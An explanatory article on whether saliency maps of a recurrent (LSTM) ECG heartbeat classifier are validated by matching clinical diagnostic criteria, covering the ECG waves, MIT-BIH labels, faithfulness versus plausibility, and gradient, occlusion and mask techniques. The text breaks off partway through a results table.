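# Does agreement with clinical ECG criteria validate saliency explanations of a recurrent heartbeat classifier?

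## What is being compared: the heartbeat, the classifier and the explanation

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, as a small voltage that changes over time. Each heartbeat produces a characteristic pattern on the trace, and cardiologists diagnose many disorders from departures from that pattern. Researchers have trained neural networks to do part of this work by classifying the trace of a single heartbeat, for example as a normal beat or one with a conduction fault. Some of these networks are recurrent, meaning that they process the measurements in the trace one after another.

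A trained network outputs a class but no explanation for it. To explain the output, researchers compute a saliency map, which gives each point of the trace a score meant to measure how much that point mattered to the output. They then compare the map with medical knowledge. If the map highlights the QRS complex, the tall, sharp part of the beat, and cardiologists applying the diagnostic criteria also examine it, researchers often cite the match as evidence that the explanation is right.

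Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2017) make the inference plainly in *Techniques for visualizing LSTMs applied to electrocardiograms*. They trained a recurrent network on beats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, a public collection of annotated recordings, reviewed its saliency maps with a cardiologist, and concluded that the salient features "align well with medical theory". They also measured how far deleting the highlighted parts lowered the network's score, but their conclusion about medical theory rests on the cardiologist's reading. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* (2022), which covers one recurrent and one convolutional network, divides each map into blocks so that whole classes of beat can be compared with clinical understanding. It treats departures from that understanding as worth investigating, because the network may have picked up noise, patient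 characteristics or something cardiologists had missed. A recent example is *X-Beat* (2026), which applies heat maps to a convolutional network that classifies images of ECGs. It takes the maps to show that the network's decision rests on the trace and not on the page layout, although it also compares them with those of an untrained network.

### The beat on the trace

Cardiologists divide a beat into waves, which are deflections from a flat baseline, and into the segments and intervals that the waves mark off. The beat normally begins in the atria, the two upper chambers, whose activation produces the small P wave. Activation then reaches the ventricles, the larger lower chambers, and produces the QRS complex: a dip (Q), a tall peak (R) and a second dip (S). Many recordings lack one or two of these. The ST segment, which is normally flat, follows while the ventricles are fully active. The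 T wave marks their electrical recovery.

Most of the adult values below come from *Electrocardiography* (Cascino and Shea, 2026), a chapter of the Merck Manual. Those for the P wave and the ST segment come from StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference.

| Part of the beat | What it covers | Typical duration |
|---|---|---|
| P wave | Activation of the atria | About 120 ms |
| PR interval | Start of the P wave to start of the QRS complex | 100–200 ms |
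| QRS complex | Activation of the ventricles | 70–100 ms |
| ST segment | End of the QRS complex to start of the T wave | About 80–120 ms |
| T wave | Recovery of the ventricles | Varies; its end is often unclear |
| QT interval | Start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave | 350–450 ms in men, 360–460 ms in women, corrected for heart rate |

The QRS complex is the tallest part of most beats because the ventricles have far more muscle than the atria. The ST segment, and the PR interval apart from its P wave, lie close to the baseline. Some diagnoses depend on the tall QRS complex, such as complete bundle branch block, a conduction fault in one of the two pathways that serve the ventricles, which widens the complex to 120 ms or more. Other diagnoses depend on a low part of the beat. First-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between atria and ventricles, appears as a PR interval longer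 than 200 ms. This interval is the distance between two landmarks and has no shape of its own.

The shape of the trace also depends on the lead. A standard ECG has 12 leads, each recording the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. Activation that travels towards a lead's positive electrode produces an upward deflection, and activation that travels away produces a downward one, so a beat with a tall R wave in one lead can have a deep S wave in another. Cardiologists usually read several leads together and take the patient's condition into account. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby gave their network a single channel, and the lead used for it varied between patients. A clinical criterion written for one lead may therefore apply poorly to some of their beats.

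### How an LSTM classifies a beat

They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries a gated memory from step to step. Each beat was 216 measurements long. The database has 360 measurements a second, so a beat covered 0.6 seconds and a 100 ms QRS complex took up 36 measurements.

At each step an LSTM takes in one new voltage together with what it has kept from the previous step. Each unit of the network holds a memory value and passes on an output value. Three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step, control the traffic:

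- new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × candidate value
- output = output gate × squashed new memory

The candidate value is computed from the current voltage and the previous outputs. "Squashed" means that the hyperbolic tangent, a fixed function, maps the memory to a value between −1 and 1. When the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, a unit keeps information from many steps earlier. When these values are reversed, it replaces most of its memory with the candidate value. Training sets the weights that determine the gates, and the same weights apply at all 216 steps.

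Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used 128 such units. At any step, another set of weights turns the 128 outputs into one score for each of four classes: normal beats, right bundle branch block (RBBB), paced beats and premature ventricular contractions (PVCs, early beats that start in the ventricles). The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Only the scores at the last step are used to classify the beat and, during training, to compare with the correct label.

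Because scores are available at every time step, we can see how the classification changes during a beat. In the examples they plotted, the network began with "normal", by far the largest class, and moved to the correct class only at the very end of the beat. This late change does not mean that the end of the beat was the important part, because the network's memory still held whatever it had kept of the much earlier QRS complex, mixed with everything else. As they point out, such a plot shows when a prediction changes but not how much each time step contributed.

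### What a saliency map adds

A saliency map is meant to explain the classifier's output for one beat and one class. It assigns a score to each of the beat's 216 points, and researchers usually show these scores as colours over the trace. Some methods calculate how sensitive the class score is to a tiny change at each point. Others blank out stretches of the beat and record how the class score changes.

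A saliency map comes from a second calculation with its own assumptions, and two methods can disagree badly about the same network. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on four convolutional networks, each for a different heart condition. For myocardial ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), the guidelines focus on the ST segment. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score backwards through the layers, placed 4.6% of its positive relevance there. A modified version placed 63.8% there for the same recordings and network. At least one of these maps misdescribes the network, but we can't tell which from the maps alone.

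### Faithfulness, plausibility and reliance

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should stop conflating the plausibility of an explanation with its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They wrote about language models, but the same distinction applies to ECG classifiers.

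They argue that a test of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation, such as a cardiologist's, nor human-provided "gold" labels. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Gold labels encode what the model *should* do, and diagnostic criteria are gold labels of this kind. The criteria point to the same part of the beat even if the network is replaced with another, or with one that has learned nothing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes more generally that metrics of this type compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. Gumpfer and colleagues, who built the most detailed ECG comparison of this sort, accept this and present their scores as a measure of plausibility.

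Their study also contains an example of a plausible explanation that is unfaithful by construction. As a baseline, they used the height of the ECG signal itself as the "map", with no network involved. They scored it by normalized coverage, on which a random map gets 0% and a map that falls wholly inside the guideline region gets 100%. The signal-height map reached 42.3% for RBBB and 21.5% for left bundle branch block (LBBB), because the guidelines for both conditions point to the QRS complex, which is tall. It did worse than chance on the two conditions whose guideline regions cover low parts of the signal. On some conditions, then, a map can fit the criteria better than chance while carrying no information about any classifier.

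Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) note in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead a user to believe that a model follows a rationale it does not use. This is a practical risk for anyone reading a saliency map.

Reliance is a property of the model rather than the saliency map. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, changes its output. For example, if narrowing a widened QRS complex to normal width lowers the RBBB score while the rest of the beat is unchanged, the network relies on QRS width. Reliance is closely linked to faithfulness, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) recasts as accurate attribution of causality to the model. A faithful saliency map gives high scores to the points on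 which the output depends. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI classifiers, describes how a heat map can seem to show focus on a lesion even though altering the highlighted region hardly changes the prediction.

### Three claims behind one match

With these terms, the opening inference comes apart into three claims.

- Claim A: the model relies on the clinical feature.
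- Claim B: the map reports what the model relies on.
- Claim C: the map agrees with the diagnostic criteria.

An expert-agreement check compares a map with the parts of the ECG that the criteria refer to, so it tests only C. The check is attractive because C should usually follow if A and B are both true. But C can also hold when A and B are not both true. In the RBBB example, the clinical feature is a widened QRS complex and the map highlights the QRS complex, so C holds in every row.

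| A: model relies on QRS width | B: map reports what the model relies on | How the map still comes to highlight the QRS complex |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network uses the width, and the map picks this up |
| Yes | No | The network uses the width, but the map follows signal height and would look the same if the network used something else |
| No | No | The network uses a shortcut, such as noise typical of certain recordings, and the map follows signal height |
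| No | Yes | The network uses the height of the QRS complex and ignores its width; the map correctly highlights the complex |

The second row is easy to overlook because the network is sound and the map looks right. But the map is not evidence that the network is sound, because it would look just as right for a network that uses a shortcut (a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not the clinical sign).

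The last row is included because a map can show where on the trace a cue lies, but not what the cue is. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby had this problem with PVCs. They read their LSTM's maps as showing that the ratio of the R peak to the S wave was important. Clinicians mainly use the duration of the QRS complex, and they found it hard to say whether duration mattered to the network at all. Gumpfer and colleagues explain that a map assigns a separate number to each point in time, while a width or a shape is a relation between points. A match on location still rules out the case where the map is faithful and the network's cue lies elsewhere on the trace.

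There is a reasonable argument for taking C more seriously. If a network classifies well, and cardiologists define the condition by a known sign, the network probably uses that sign, and a map that misses it is probably wrong. Gumpfer and colleagues reason roughly this way. Their networks were accurate, they analysed only correctly detected cases, and earlier work had found that the same architecture focused on the right leads. This is a sensible way to compare maps, but it assumes A in order to judge B. Researchers who use a map to show that their network has learned proper cardiology are instead assuming B to conclude A. The same match cannot support both inferences, because each assumes what the other is meant to establish.

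When the shortcut is known, one can measure whether one claim holds without another in practice. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with convolutional and transformer-based image classifiers. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added cues that correlated with the correct label, such as a coloured square in the corner. They then trained some networks to produce maps that concentrated on the clothing. This raised the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images where the cue no longer predicted the label rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing removed raised that accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average, and shifted the networks' reliance more clearly towards the clothing. However, in one setting with strongly predictive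 backgrounds, the same training lowered the measured faithfulness of all six explanation methods.

The images are synthetic and the faithfulness score depends on how the input is perturbed, so the effect sizes should not be applied to heartbeats. The separation itself is hard to dismiss, since some of the most faithful maps came from networks without such guidance, and they were faithful because they highlighted the coloured square.

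## Writing diagnostic criteria as a reference for a map

To compare a saliency map with diagnostic criteria, researchers need to locate the criteria on the ECG trace. They usually mark a reference region, the part of the heartbeat that a reader inspects to apply a criterion. For the criterion "the QRS complex lasts at least 120 ms", the region is the QRS complex. The region would be the same if the criterion said "at most 120 ms", so the conversion loses information. How much it loses depends on the kind of criterion and on how researchers recorded, cut and filtered the beats.

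### What the MIT-BIH labels record

The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, which van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used, has labels but no reference regions. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes 48 two-channel recordings of about half an hour each, made from 47 people at Boston's Beth Israel Hospital between 1975 and 1979. The database combines 23 recordings picked at random with 25 chosen to include uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, so its mix of beats does not reflect the mix in ordinary patients.

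The *Introduction* to the database on PhysioNet, the online archive that distributes it, describes how the beats were labelled. A simple detector found QRS complexes by their steep slopes and marked every one as a normal beat. Two cardiologists then independently corrected printed charts of each recording, adding missed beats, deleting false detections and relabelling every abnormal beat. Reviewers resolved the cardiologists' disagreements by consensus. In 1983 the maintainers moved nearly all the labels to the largest nearby peak or trough of a filtered signal, which is usually the R peak.

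The result is about 110,000 beat labels, each with a position and a beat type. An RBBB label therefore identifies the beat type without recording the evidence for it, such as where the QRS complex starts and ends, how wide it is or whether it has a second R wave. A "normal" label is even weaker, because a beat kept that label unless a cardiologist changed it. In recording 214, every LBBB beat was originally labelled normal. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* lists 2,003 of them in the corrected version. It also shows that RBBB beats come from only six recordings and paced beats from four, which could let a classifier learn shortcuts.

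Marking a fixed stretch on either side of such a label gives a region, and this works for a narrow, symmetrical complex. In an RBBB beat with two R waves, though, the label sits on whichever deflection is larger, and a stretch centred there can miss part of the complex. Some labels have also been misplaced. In 2003 the maintainers moved 26 PVC labels in recording 119 by up to 74 ms (27 measurements), more than half the length of a 120 ms QRS complex.

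### Databases that mark the waves

Other databases mark the missing boundaries, but for different beats. According to PhysioNet, the QT Database contains 105 fifteen-minute excerpts, some from MIT-BIH recordings. Cardiologists marked where the P wave, QRS complex and T wave begin or end in 3,622 beats. They marked only beats that a program had classified as normal and whose neighbours were also normal. This excludes PVCs, for which QRS width matters a great deal.

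*Lobachevsky University Electrocardiography Database* (Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues, 2021) also covers abnormal beats. The database (LUDB) has 200 ten-second recordings with all 12 leads. Cardiologists marked the waves in each lead separately, 58,429 in total, and every recording has a diagnosis. Of these databases, LUDB is the closest to what an expert-agreement check needs, but only four recordings have complete RBBB, four have complete LBBB and six have single PVCs. It is large enough to test software that finds wave boundaries, but too small to judge a classifier's maps class by class.

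*PTB-XL+, a comprehensive electrocardiographic feature dataset* (Strodthoff, Mehari and Nagel, 2023) supplements PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 twelve-lead recordings, with measurements from two commercial algorithms and one open-source algorithm. It also provides median beats and, for some algorithms, the positions of landmarks on the trace. Researchers can compare the measured QRS duration directly with the 120 ms criterion. However, a median beat summarises a whole recording, so it suits a persistent conduction fault better than an occasional PVC. The reference also comes from software rather than a cardiologist.

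For a network trained on MIT-BIH beats, researchers have to take the criteria from guidelines and find most of the wave boundaries themselves. Moody and Mark point to separate P-wave annotations for twelve of the recordings, but these help only with criteria that involve the P wave.

### The criteria for each type of beat

*AHA/ACCF/HRS Recommendations for the Standardization and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram*, by Surawicz, Childers and colleagues, set out criteria for ventricular conduction faults in 2009 on behalf of three American cardiology bodies. Under these criteria, a QRS duration above 110 ms is abnormal in anyone older than 16. Healthy people sometimes exceed this limit. Among 725 normal men, durations averaged 95 ms and ranged from 74 to 114 ms. A normal beat must also lack the signs of the other classes, so no single part of the trace can show that it is normal.

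Complete RBBB in adults requires three findings together:

- a QRS duration of at least 120 ms
- a second R wave in lead V1 or V2, usually wider than the first (a minority of patients have one wide, often notched R wave instead)
- an S wave in leads I and V6 that lasts longer than the R wave, or longer than 40 ms

Leads V1 to V6 use electrodes placed across the chest from the patient's right to left, and lead I records the heart's electrical activity from the left. When V1 shows a single dominant R wave, Surawicz and colleagues also require that wave to peak more than 50 ms after the QRS complex begins.

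Complete LBBB has the same minimum duration but a different shape. The R wave is broad and notched or slurred in the left-sided leads I, aVL, V5 and V6. In V5 and V6 it peaks more than 60 ms after the start of the complex. The small initial q wave is absent from I, V5 and V6. The ST segment and T wave usually point in the opposite direction to the QRS complex.

These criteria concern impulses that reach the ventricles from above. PVCs and ventricular paced beats start in the ventricles, so they need other criteria. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's cardiologist named signs for both. For paced beats, the sign is a narrow pacing spike followed by an R wave or sometimes a Q wave. For PVCs, the signs are QRS duration and, in some leads, an S wave that is deep relative to the R peak. A PVC is also premature by definition. Because the cardiologist gave no numerical thresholds, expert agreement can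 be checked less exactly for these two classes than for bundle branch block.

The criteria differ in how much of them survives conversion into a region:

| Type of criterion | Example | What a highlighted region can express |
|---|---|---|
| Region | A pacing spike before the QRS complex | The position of the spike |
| Duration | QRS complex of at least 120 ms (RBBB, LBBB) | The position of the complex, but not that it is too long |
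| Shape | Second R wave (RBBB); broad, notched R wave (LBBB) | The position of the wave or notch, but not its form |
| Ratio | S wave deep relative to the R peak (some PVCs) | The two waves, but not the comparison between them |
| Timing | Beat arrives earlier than expected (PVC) | Nothing, if the map covers only one beat |
| Pattern across leads | Second R wave in V1 with a long S wave in I and V6 (RBBB) | The right leads, but only if each lead has its own region |
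| Absence | No q wave in I, V5 and V6 (LBBB) | The place where the wave would have been |

### What a region leaves out

A highlighted QRS complex is compatible with most of the criteria in the table but fully represents few of them. For example, the two bundle branch blocks affect opposite sides of the heart and produce QRS complexes of different shapes, but Gumpfer and colleagues gave them the same reference region, the QRS complex in all 12 leads. A map that fits the RBBB region perfectly would fit the LBBB region equally well, even if the network had confused the two conditions.

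A region can also be too narrow. Surawicz and colleagues include the direction of the ST segment and T wave among the LBBB criteria. If the region covers only the QRS complex, a map that highlights the T wave scores lower, even though a cardiologist would look there too. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that their regions encode the dominant cues, so scoring against them may undervalue maps that capture more distributed patterns.

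Duration raises a less obvious problem, because the evidence for a wave's duration can lie outside the wave. Suppose a network detects a widened QRS complex by checking whether the voltage is still far from the baseline 70 ms after the R peak. In a widened beat, this point can lie inside the QRS complex, where a faithful map highlights it. In a normal beat, the complex has ended by then, so the same point lies in the ST segment. A faithful map of the normal beat may well highlight a flat part of that segment, because the lack of a deflection there is evidence for "normal". This map looks wrong when scored against the QRS complex, although the network is using QRS width in both beats.

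Criteria that span several leads are even harder to apply to MIT-BIH recordings. According to PhysioNet, the upper signal in most of them is a modified lead II and the lower signal is usually a modified V1. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby used only the upper signal, so for most patients their network had no data from the leads for which the RBBB shape criteria were written. Their cardiologist nevertheless recognised two RBBB signs in the highlighted parts, a wide S wave and the extra bump of a double R wave. Those readings may be correct, since a conduction fault affects every lead, but they depend on the cardiologist's judgement about how the signs appear in a different lead.

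The duration criterion carries over more easily, though not exactly. Surawicz and colleagues recommend measuring from the earliest start to the latest end of the QRS complex across all leads. This gives a longer duration than any single lead, so a complex that meets the 120 ms threshold on a 12-lead ECG may fall short of it in one channel. Adding the second channel can introduce a timing error, because some of the original tape recorders shifted the two signals against each other by as much as 40 ms, a third of a 120 ms complex. A region marked on one channel can therefore miss part of the same complex on the other.

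### A worked example: a PVC in a 0.6-second window

In van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's window of 216 measurements, a 140 ms QRS complex from a PVC covers about 50 measurements, or 23% of the window. A normal complex of 95 ms covers about 34, or 16%.

If researchers fit the region to each beat's own QRS complex, a map that lies wholly inside the complex gets a full score in both cases. The clinical sign, the difference between 50 and 34 measurements, affects the length of the region but not how well the map matches it. The 110 ms and 120 ms thresholds are also fewer than four measurements apart, aVery small difference that many maps can't show. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, for example, tested maps made by blanking out 25 measurements of the beat at a time, or about 69 ms.

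Prematurity cannot be measured directly from this window. Showing that a beat is early requires comparing the interval before it with the usual interval between beats. This takes at least three R peaks, which fit into 0.6 seconds only at heart rates of about 200 beats a minute or more. The window may still contain indirect signs, such as a missing P wave or the end of the previous beat's T wave. These have some clinical meaning, and a network could learn to use them, but saliency on them would be counted as an error if the reference region were restricted to the QRS complex.

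Even with a longer window, prematurity would not mark every PVC equally clearly. PhysioNet describes the PVCs in recordings 201 and 202, which come from the same man, as late-cycle, meaning they arrive only slightly early. Late-cycle PVCs are also common in recording 213, where the early impulse often merges with a normal one to produce a fusion beat. The cardiologists labelled 362 fusion beats and 220 PVCs in that recording, and the fusion beats range in shape from almost normal to almost identical to a PVC. A single reference for "PVC" has to cover beats near both ends of this range.

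*Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* instead cut each beat halfway to its neighbours and padded it with zeros to 430 measurements per lead, for both its convolutional network and its LSTM. The part before the R peak is then half the interval from the previous beat, so it is short when a beat comes early. This puts information about prematurity back into the input, through the length of the segment and the amount of padding. If a network used that information, a faithful map could highlight the zeros. No guideline includes a region for padding, and a cardiologist would probably think such a map was faulty, even though the network would be using a legitimate clinical sign.

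### What filtering does to the criteria

Before cutting out the beats, van der Westhuizen and Lasenby passed the signal through a 3 to 45 Hz band-pass filter. The filter weakens slower variations, such as the drift caused by breathing, and faster ones, such as mains interference. Most of the QRS complex lies between these limits, so the filter weakens it less than the slow parts of the beat and the pacing spikes.

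A raised or lowered ST segment is a displacement that lasts around a tenth of a second and often runs into the T wave. Much of this displacement is low-frequency, so the filter reduces it. The filter can also create a false displacement. If it removes the trace's average level completely, the areas above and below zero must cancel out. A shift in the opposite direction must then balance a tall, wide QRS complex, and part of that shift can fall on the ST segment. The size of this effect depends on the filter's design. Where it occurs, the ST measurements contain information about the QRS complex, and a map that highlights them may reflect the network's use of QRS width.

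This matters little for the position of the QRS complex, the main reference for RBBB and PVC. It would matter much more for ischemia, where the ST segment is the criterion, and for the LBBB criterion about the direction of the ST segment and T wave.

Pacing spikes lose high-frequency detail in recording and filtering. A pacemaker pulse typically lasts about a millisecond, while the database has one measurement every 2.8 ms. PhysioNet warns that the original tapes do not reproduce the pulses well enough for software to recognise them by height and duration alone. An ideal 45 Hz cut-off then spreads even an instantaneous pulse into a bump about 22 ms wide, or eight measurements, with small ripples on either side. The "narrow upstroke" that the cardiologist cited as a sign of pacing is therefore broader and lower in the network's input, and it can run into the start of the QRS complex. Researchers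 should draw any reference region for the spike on the filtered trace.

### When cardiologists disagree

The reference is also uncertain where the people who made it disagreed. *Improving ECG Classification Interpretability using Saliency Maps* cites a 2001 study in which 33% of ECGs had some discrepancy in interpretation. The MIT-BIH labels give only the consensus, so a beat on which both cardiologists agreed at once looks the same as one they had to discuss. PhysioNet's notes describe recording 203 as "a very difficult record, even for humans", and recording 207, whose patient alternates between left and right bundle branch block, as "extremely difficult". On such recordings, a mismatch between map and criteria is weaker evidence against the map. PTB-XL keeps more of this uncertainty because each diagnostic statement comes with a confidence score. Gumpfer and colleagues used only statements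 with a score of at least 80%.

Disagreement about where a QRS complex starts and ends can change a diagnosis while barely changing the reference region. Suppose one cardiologist measures a complex at 125 ms, and another places the start 10 ms later and the end 10 ms earlier, giving 105 ms. The first value is long enough for complete bundle branch block, and the second is normal. But the reference region only shrinks from 21% to 17.5% of a 0.6-second window, and a map centred on the R peak will score much the same against either version. The region is less sensitive to this disagreement because it marks where the complex lies and doesn't include the duration threshold used for diagnosis. Gumpfer and colleagues found similar stability when they moved the edges of their regions by up to 2% of the beat, which didn't change the broad ranking of explanation methods.

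## Computing saliency for a recurrent network

Researchers need a saliency map to compare with the reference region. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby tried four techniques for computing one on the same LSTM. Below, x(1), x(2), …, x(T) are the voltages of one beat, with T = 216, and s is the LSTM's pre-softmax score for one class at the last step.

| Technique | Question it answers | Runs of the network per beat |
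|---|---|---|
| Class score over time | At which point in the beat does the classification change? | 1 |
| Input gradient | Which voltages would change s most if they changed very slightly? | 1, plus 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | How far does s fall when a constant replaces a stretch of fixed width? | About 240 for a width of 25 |
| Learned deletion mask | Which small, smooth deletion lowers s most? | 500, each with a backward pass |

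They used the score of the correct class as s, so if the LSTM misclassified a beat, the map concerns the class it should have chosen. The score also leaves out the competing classes. Deleting part of a beat can lower the RBBB and "normal" scores together, and the map then shows a strong effect even though the classification stays the same.

### Class score over time

An LSTM has a set of outputs h(t) at every step, so researchers can apply the final classification weights V early:

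p(t) = softmax(V × h(t))

Plotting p(t) against t shows how the LSTM would have classified the beat from its first t measurements, and so how much of the sequence it needs. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby also trained an LSTM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they fed in pixel by pixel. It classified one "5" confidently from about halfway through, but got one "4" right only at the very end.

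The curve shows when the classification changes, not how much each measurement contributed, so a check for agreement with experts has to use one of the other techniques.

### Input gradient

The input gradient measures how steeply the class score changes with each voltage:

g(t) = |∂s/∂x(t)|

Backpropagation, which is also used to compute weight updates during training, gives all 216 values in one backward pass. The map relies on the fact that any smooth function is approximately linear over small changes. If every voltage changes by a small amount d(t), the score changes by about the sum of ∂s/∂x(t) × d(t), so points with large gradients affect the score most.

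The gradient gives a linear approximation of the score, which holds only for small changes in the input. Suppose a QRS complex is so wide that the RBBB score has levelled off. Narrowing it by one measurement then hardly changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero, although narrowing it to normal width would change the classification. The gradient map therefore fails to show that the LSTM relies on QRS width. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby call the linear approximation a bad one for LSTMs, and the maps they made with it were their least interpretable.

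Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, describe two common refinements. "Gradient × input" multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline signal b, usually all zeros or an average, and moves in a straight line to the actual beat:

IG(t) = (x(t) − b(t)) × average of ∂s/∂x(t) along the line from b to x

The averaging helps when the score has levelled off, because part of the line usually crosses a range where the score was still rising. With a zero baseline, both refinements also multiply by the signal's height, which favours tall waves.

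### Occlusion with a sliding window

Occlusion needs no derivatives. Researchers replace a stretch of width w with a constant k, run the LSTM again and record s, then move the stretch along by one step and repeat. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby combined the recorded scores as follows:

v(t) = sum of s over all runs that left x(t) intact

They shortened the deleted stretch at both ends of the beat so that every point was deleted equally often. If x(t) is important, the runs that delete it have low scores. v(t) excludes those low scores, but the sums for most other points include them, so v(t) is high. Finally, they rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, so even a beat whose score barely changed gets a map with a bright maximum.

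The window width w limits how precisely a map can locate important measurements. Suppose s depends on a single measurement and w is 25, the width used for the ECG comparison. Every neighbour within 24 steps shares some of its windows with that measurement, so the map shows a triangle 49 steps wide, or 136 ms, which is longer than a normal QRS complex. Narrow windows can miss important points, because if adjacent points carry much the same information, the LSTM still has enough after two are deleted and the score hardly falls. On the digits, a width of 2 missed many apparently important strokes, while a width of 10 stretched the highlighted regions too far.

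The effect of deleting part of an input depends on the replacement value k. In the digit images, k = 0 matches the black background and erases a stroke, while k = 0.5 can produce a saliency map that looks like a photographic negative. In a filtered ECG, zero is close to the baseline, so k = 0 flattens a wave but barely changes an already flat segment. This replacement also gives the LSTM an unnatural beat.

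*TempShap* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter, in tests on forecasting models. The tests score explanation methods by deleting the inputs that each one ranks as important. With the rankings unchanged, one method beat a rival in 24 of 27 runs when the deleted values were replaced by averages, but in only 3 of 27 when they were replaced by estimates based on the remaining values.

### A learned deletion mask

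The fourth technique searches for a good deletion instead of trying every position of a fixed window. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby adapted it from a method that Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi had proposed for images. Each point of the beat gets a mask value m(t) between 0 and 1, and the masked beat is

y(t) = m(t) × x(t) + k × (1 − m(t))

A value of 1 keeps the voltage, a value of 0 replaces it with k, and values in between mix the two. The procedure then looks for the mask that minimises

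J = λ₁ × Σ (1 − m(t)) + λ₂ × Σ |m(t+1) − m(t)| + s(y)

- The first term is the size penalty. It adds up how much of the beat the mask deletes, and λ₁ sets the price of each deleted point.
- The second term is the smoothness penalty. It adds up the jumps between neighbouring mask values, and λ₂ sets the price of each jump.
- The third term, s(y), is the class score of the masked beat, which a successful deletion lowers.

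Suppose λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.001, the value they used for λ₂. Deleting one block of 36 points from the middle of a beat adds a penalty of 0.36 for size and 0.002 for its two edges, so it improves the objective only if the score falls by more than 0.362. Deleting 36 separate points adds the same size penalty but an edge penalty of 0.072. The smoothness penalty therefore discourages scattered deletions, which can lower the score through quirks of the network. A higher λ₁ shrinks the highlighted area. They report that changing the weights altered the size of the important regions but left the important features the same.

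Every mask value started at 1 and was adjusted over 500 rounds using gradients. The saliency map is 1 minus the rescaled mask, so deleted points appear important.

They judged the learned mask the best of their techniques, partly because deleting what it highlighted lowered the class score most. This comparison favours the mask, since it is trained to lower that score. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes two newer mask methods as "near-oracles on fidelity metrics by construction" for the same reason. A large fall in the score shows that the deletion affects the LSTM, but it is weaker evidence that the mask describes how the LSTM handles the intact beat.

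### Why gradients fade in an LSTM

A gradient at an early point of the beat has to pass back through every later step. The effect follows from the update rule for a unit's memory c(t), with forget gate f(t) and input gate i(t):

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × candidate(t)

If the old memory c(t−1) changes slightly, the new memory changes by f(t) times as much. Following this route from the last step T back to step t gives, for each unit,

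∂s/∂x(t) ≈ [∂s/∂h(T) × ∂h(T)/∂c(T)] × [f(T) × f(T−1) × … × f(t+1)] × ∂c(t)/∂x(t)

Only the middle bracket grows longer as t moves away from the end, gaining one forget-gate value below 1 per step. A gate of 0.95 keeps 95% from one step to the next, but only about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) over 100 steps. Over the same 100 steps, a gate of 0.99 keeps 37% and a gate of 0.999 keeps 90%.

The formula is approximate because earlier outputs also influence later gates and candidate values. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) argue in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this influence also fades if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix is below 1. Their approximation also multiplies by the output gate and the slope of the tanh function applied to the memory at every step. Neither factor exceeds 1, so it predicts even faster fading.

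Fading also affects learned masks, because the search for a mask uses gradients. Leaving the smoothness penalty aside, a mask value starts to fall from 1 only if

(x(t) − k) × ∂s/∂x(t) > λ₁

If the gradient has faded enough, the size penalty outweighs it and the point stays in the beat, whatever its role in the classification. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby's masks did highlight parts of the QRS complex, so the gradients in their LSTM cannot have vanished entirely. Occlusion doesn't use derivatives, so it avoids this problem, but it still shows little effect if the LSTM has actually lost the early information.

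### The block experiments of 2019

Ismail and colleagues tested the effect on artificial data in which they knew which values distinguished the classes. Each example started as random noise, with 100 features over 100 time steps. They added 1 to a block of values for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block covered the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. Since everything outside the block was noise, an accurate network must have used at least part of the block.

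They used the plain input gradient as the saliency map and compared several versions of the LSTM. Max-pooling takes each unit's largest output over all steps instead of its last output. Self-attention classifies from a weighted mix of the outputs at all steps. Input-cell attention, their proposal, feeds a weighted mix of all the inputs so far into the LSTM at every step. Each table cell below gives the accuracy, then the overlap between map and data on a scale from 0 to 1.

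| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max-pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

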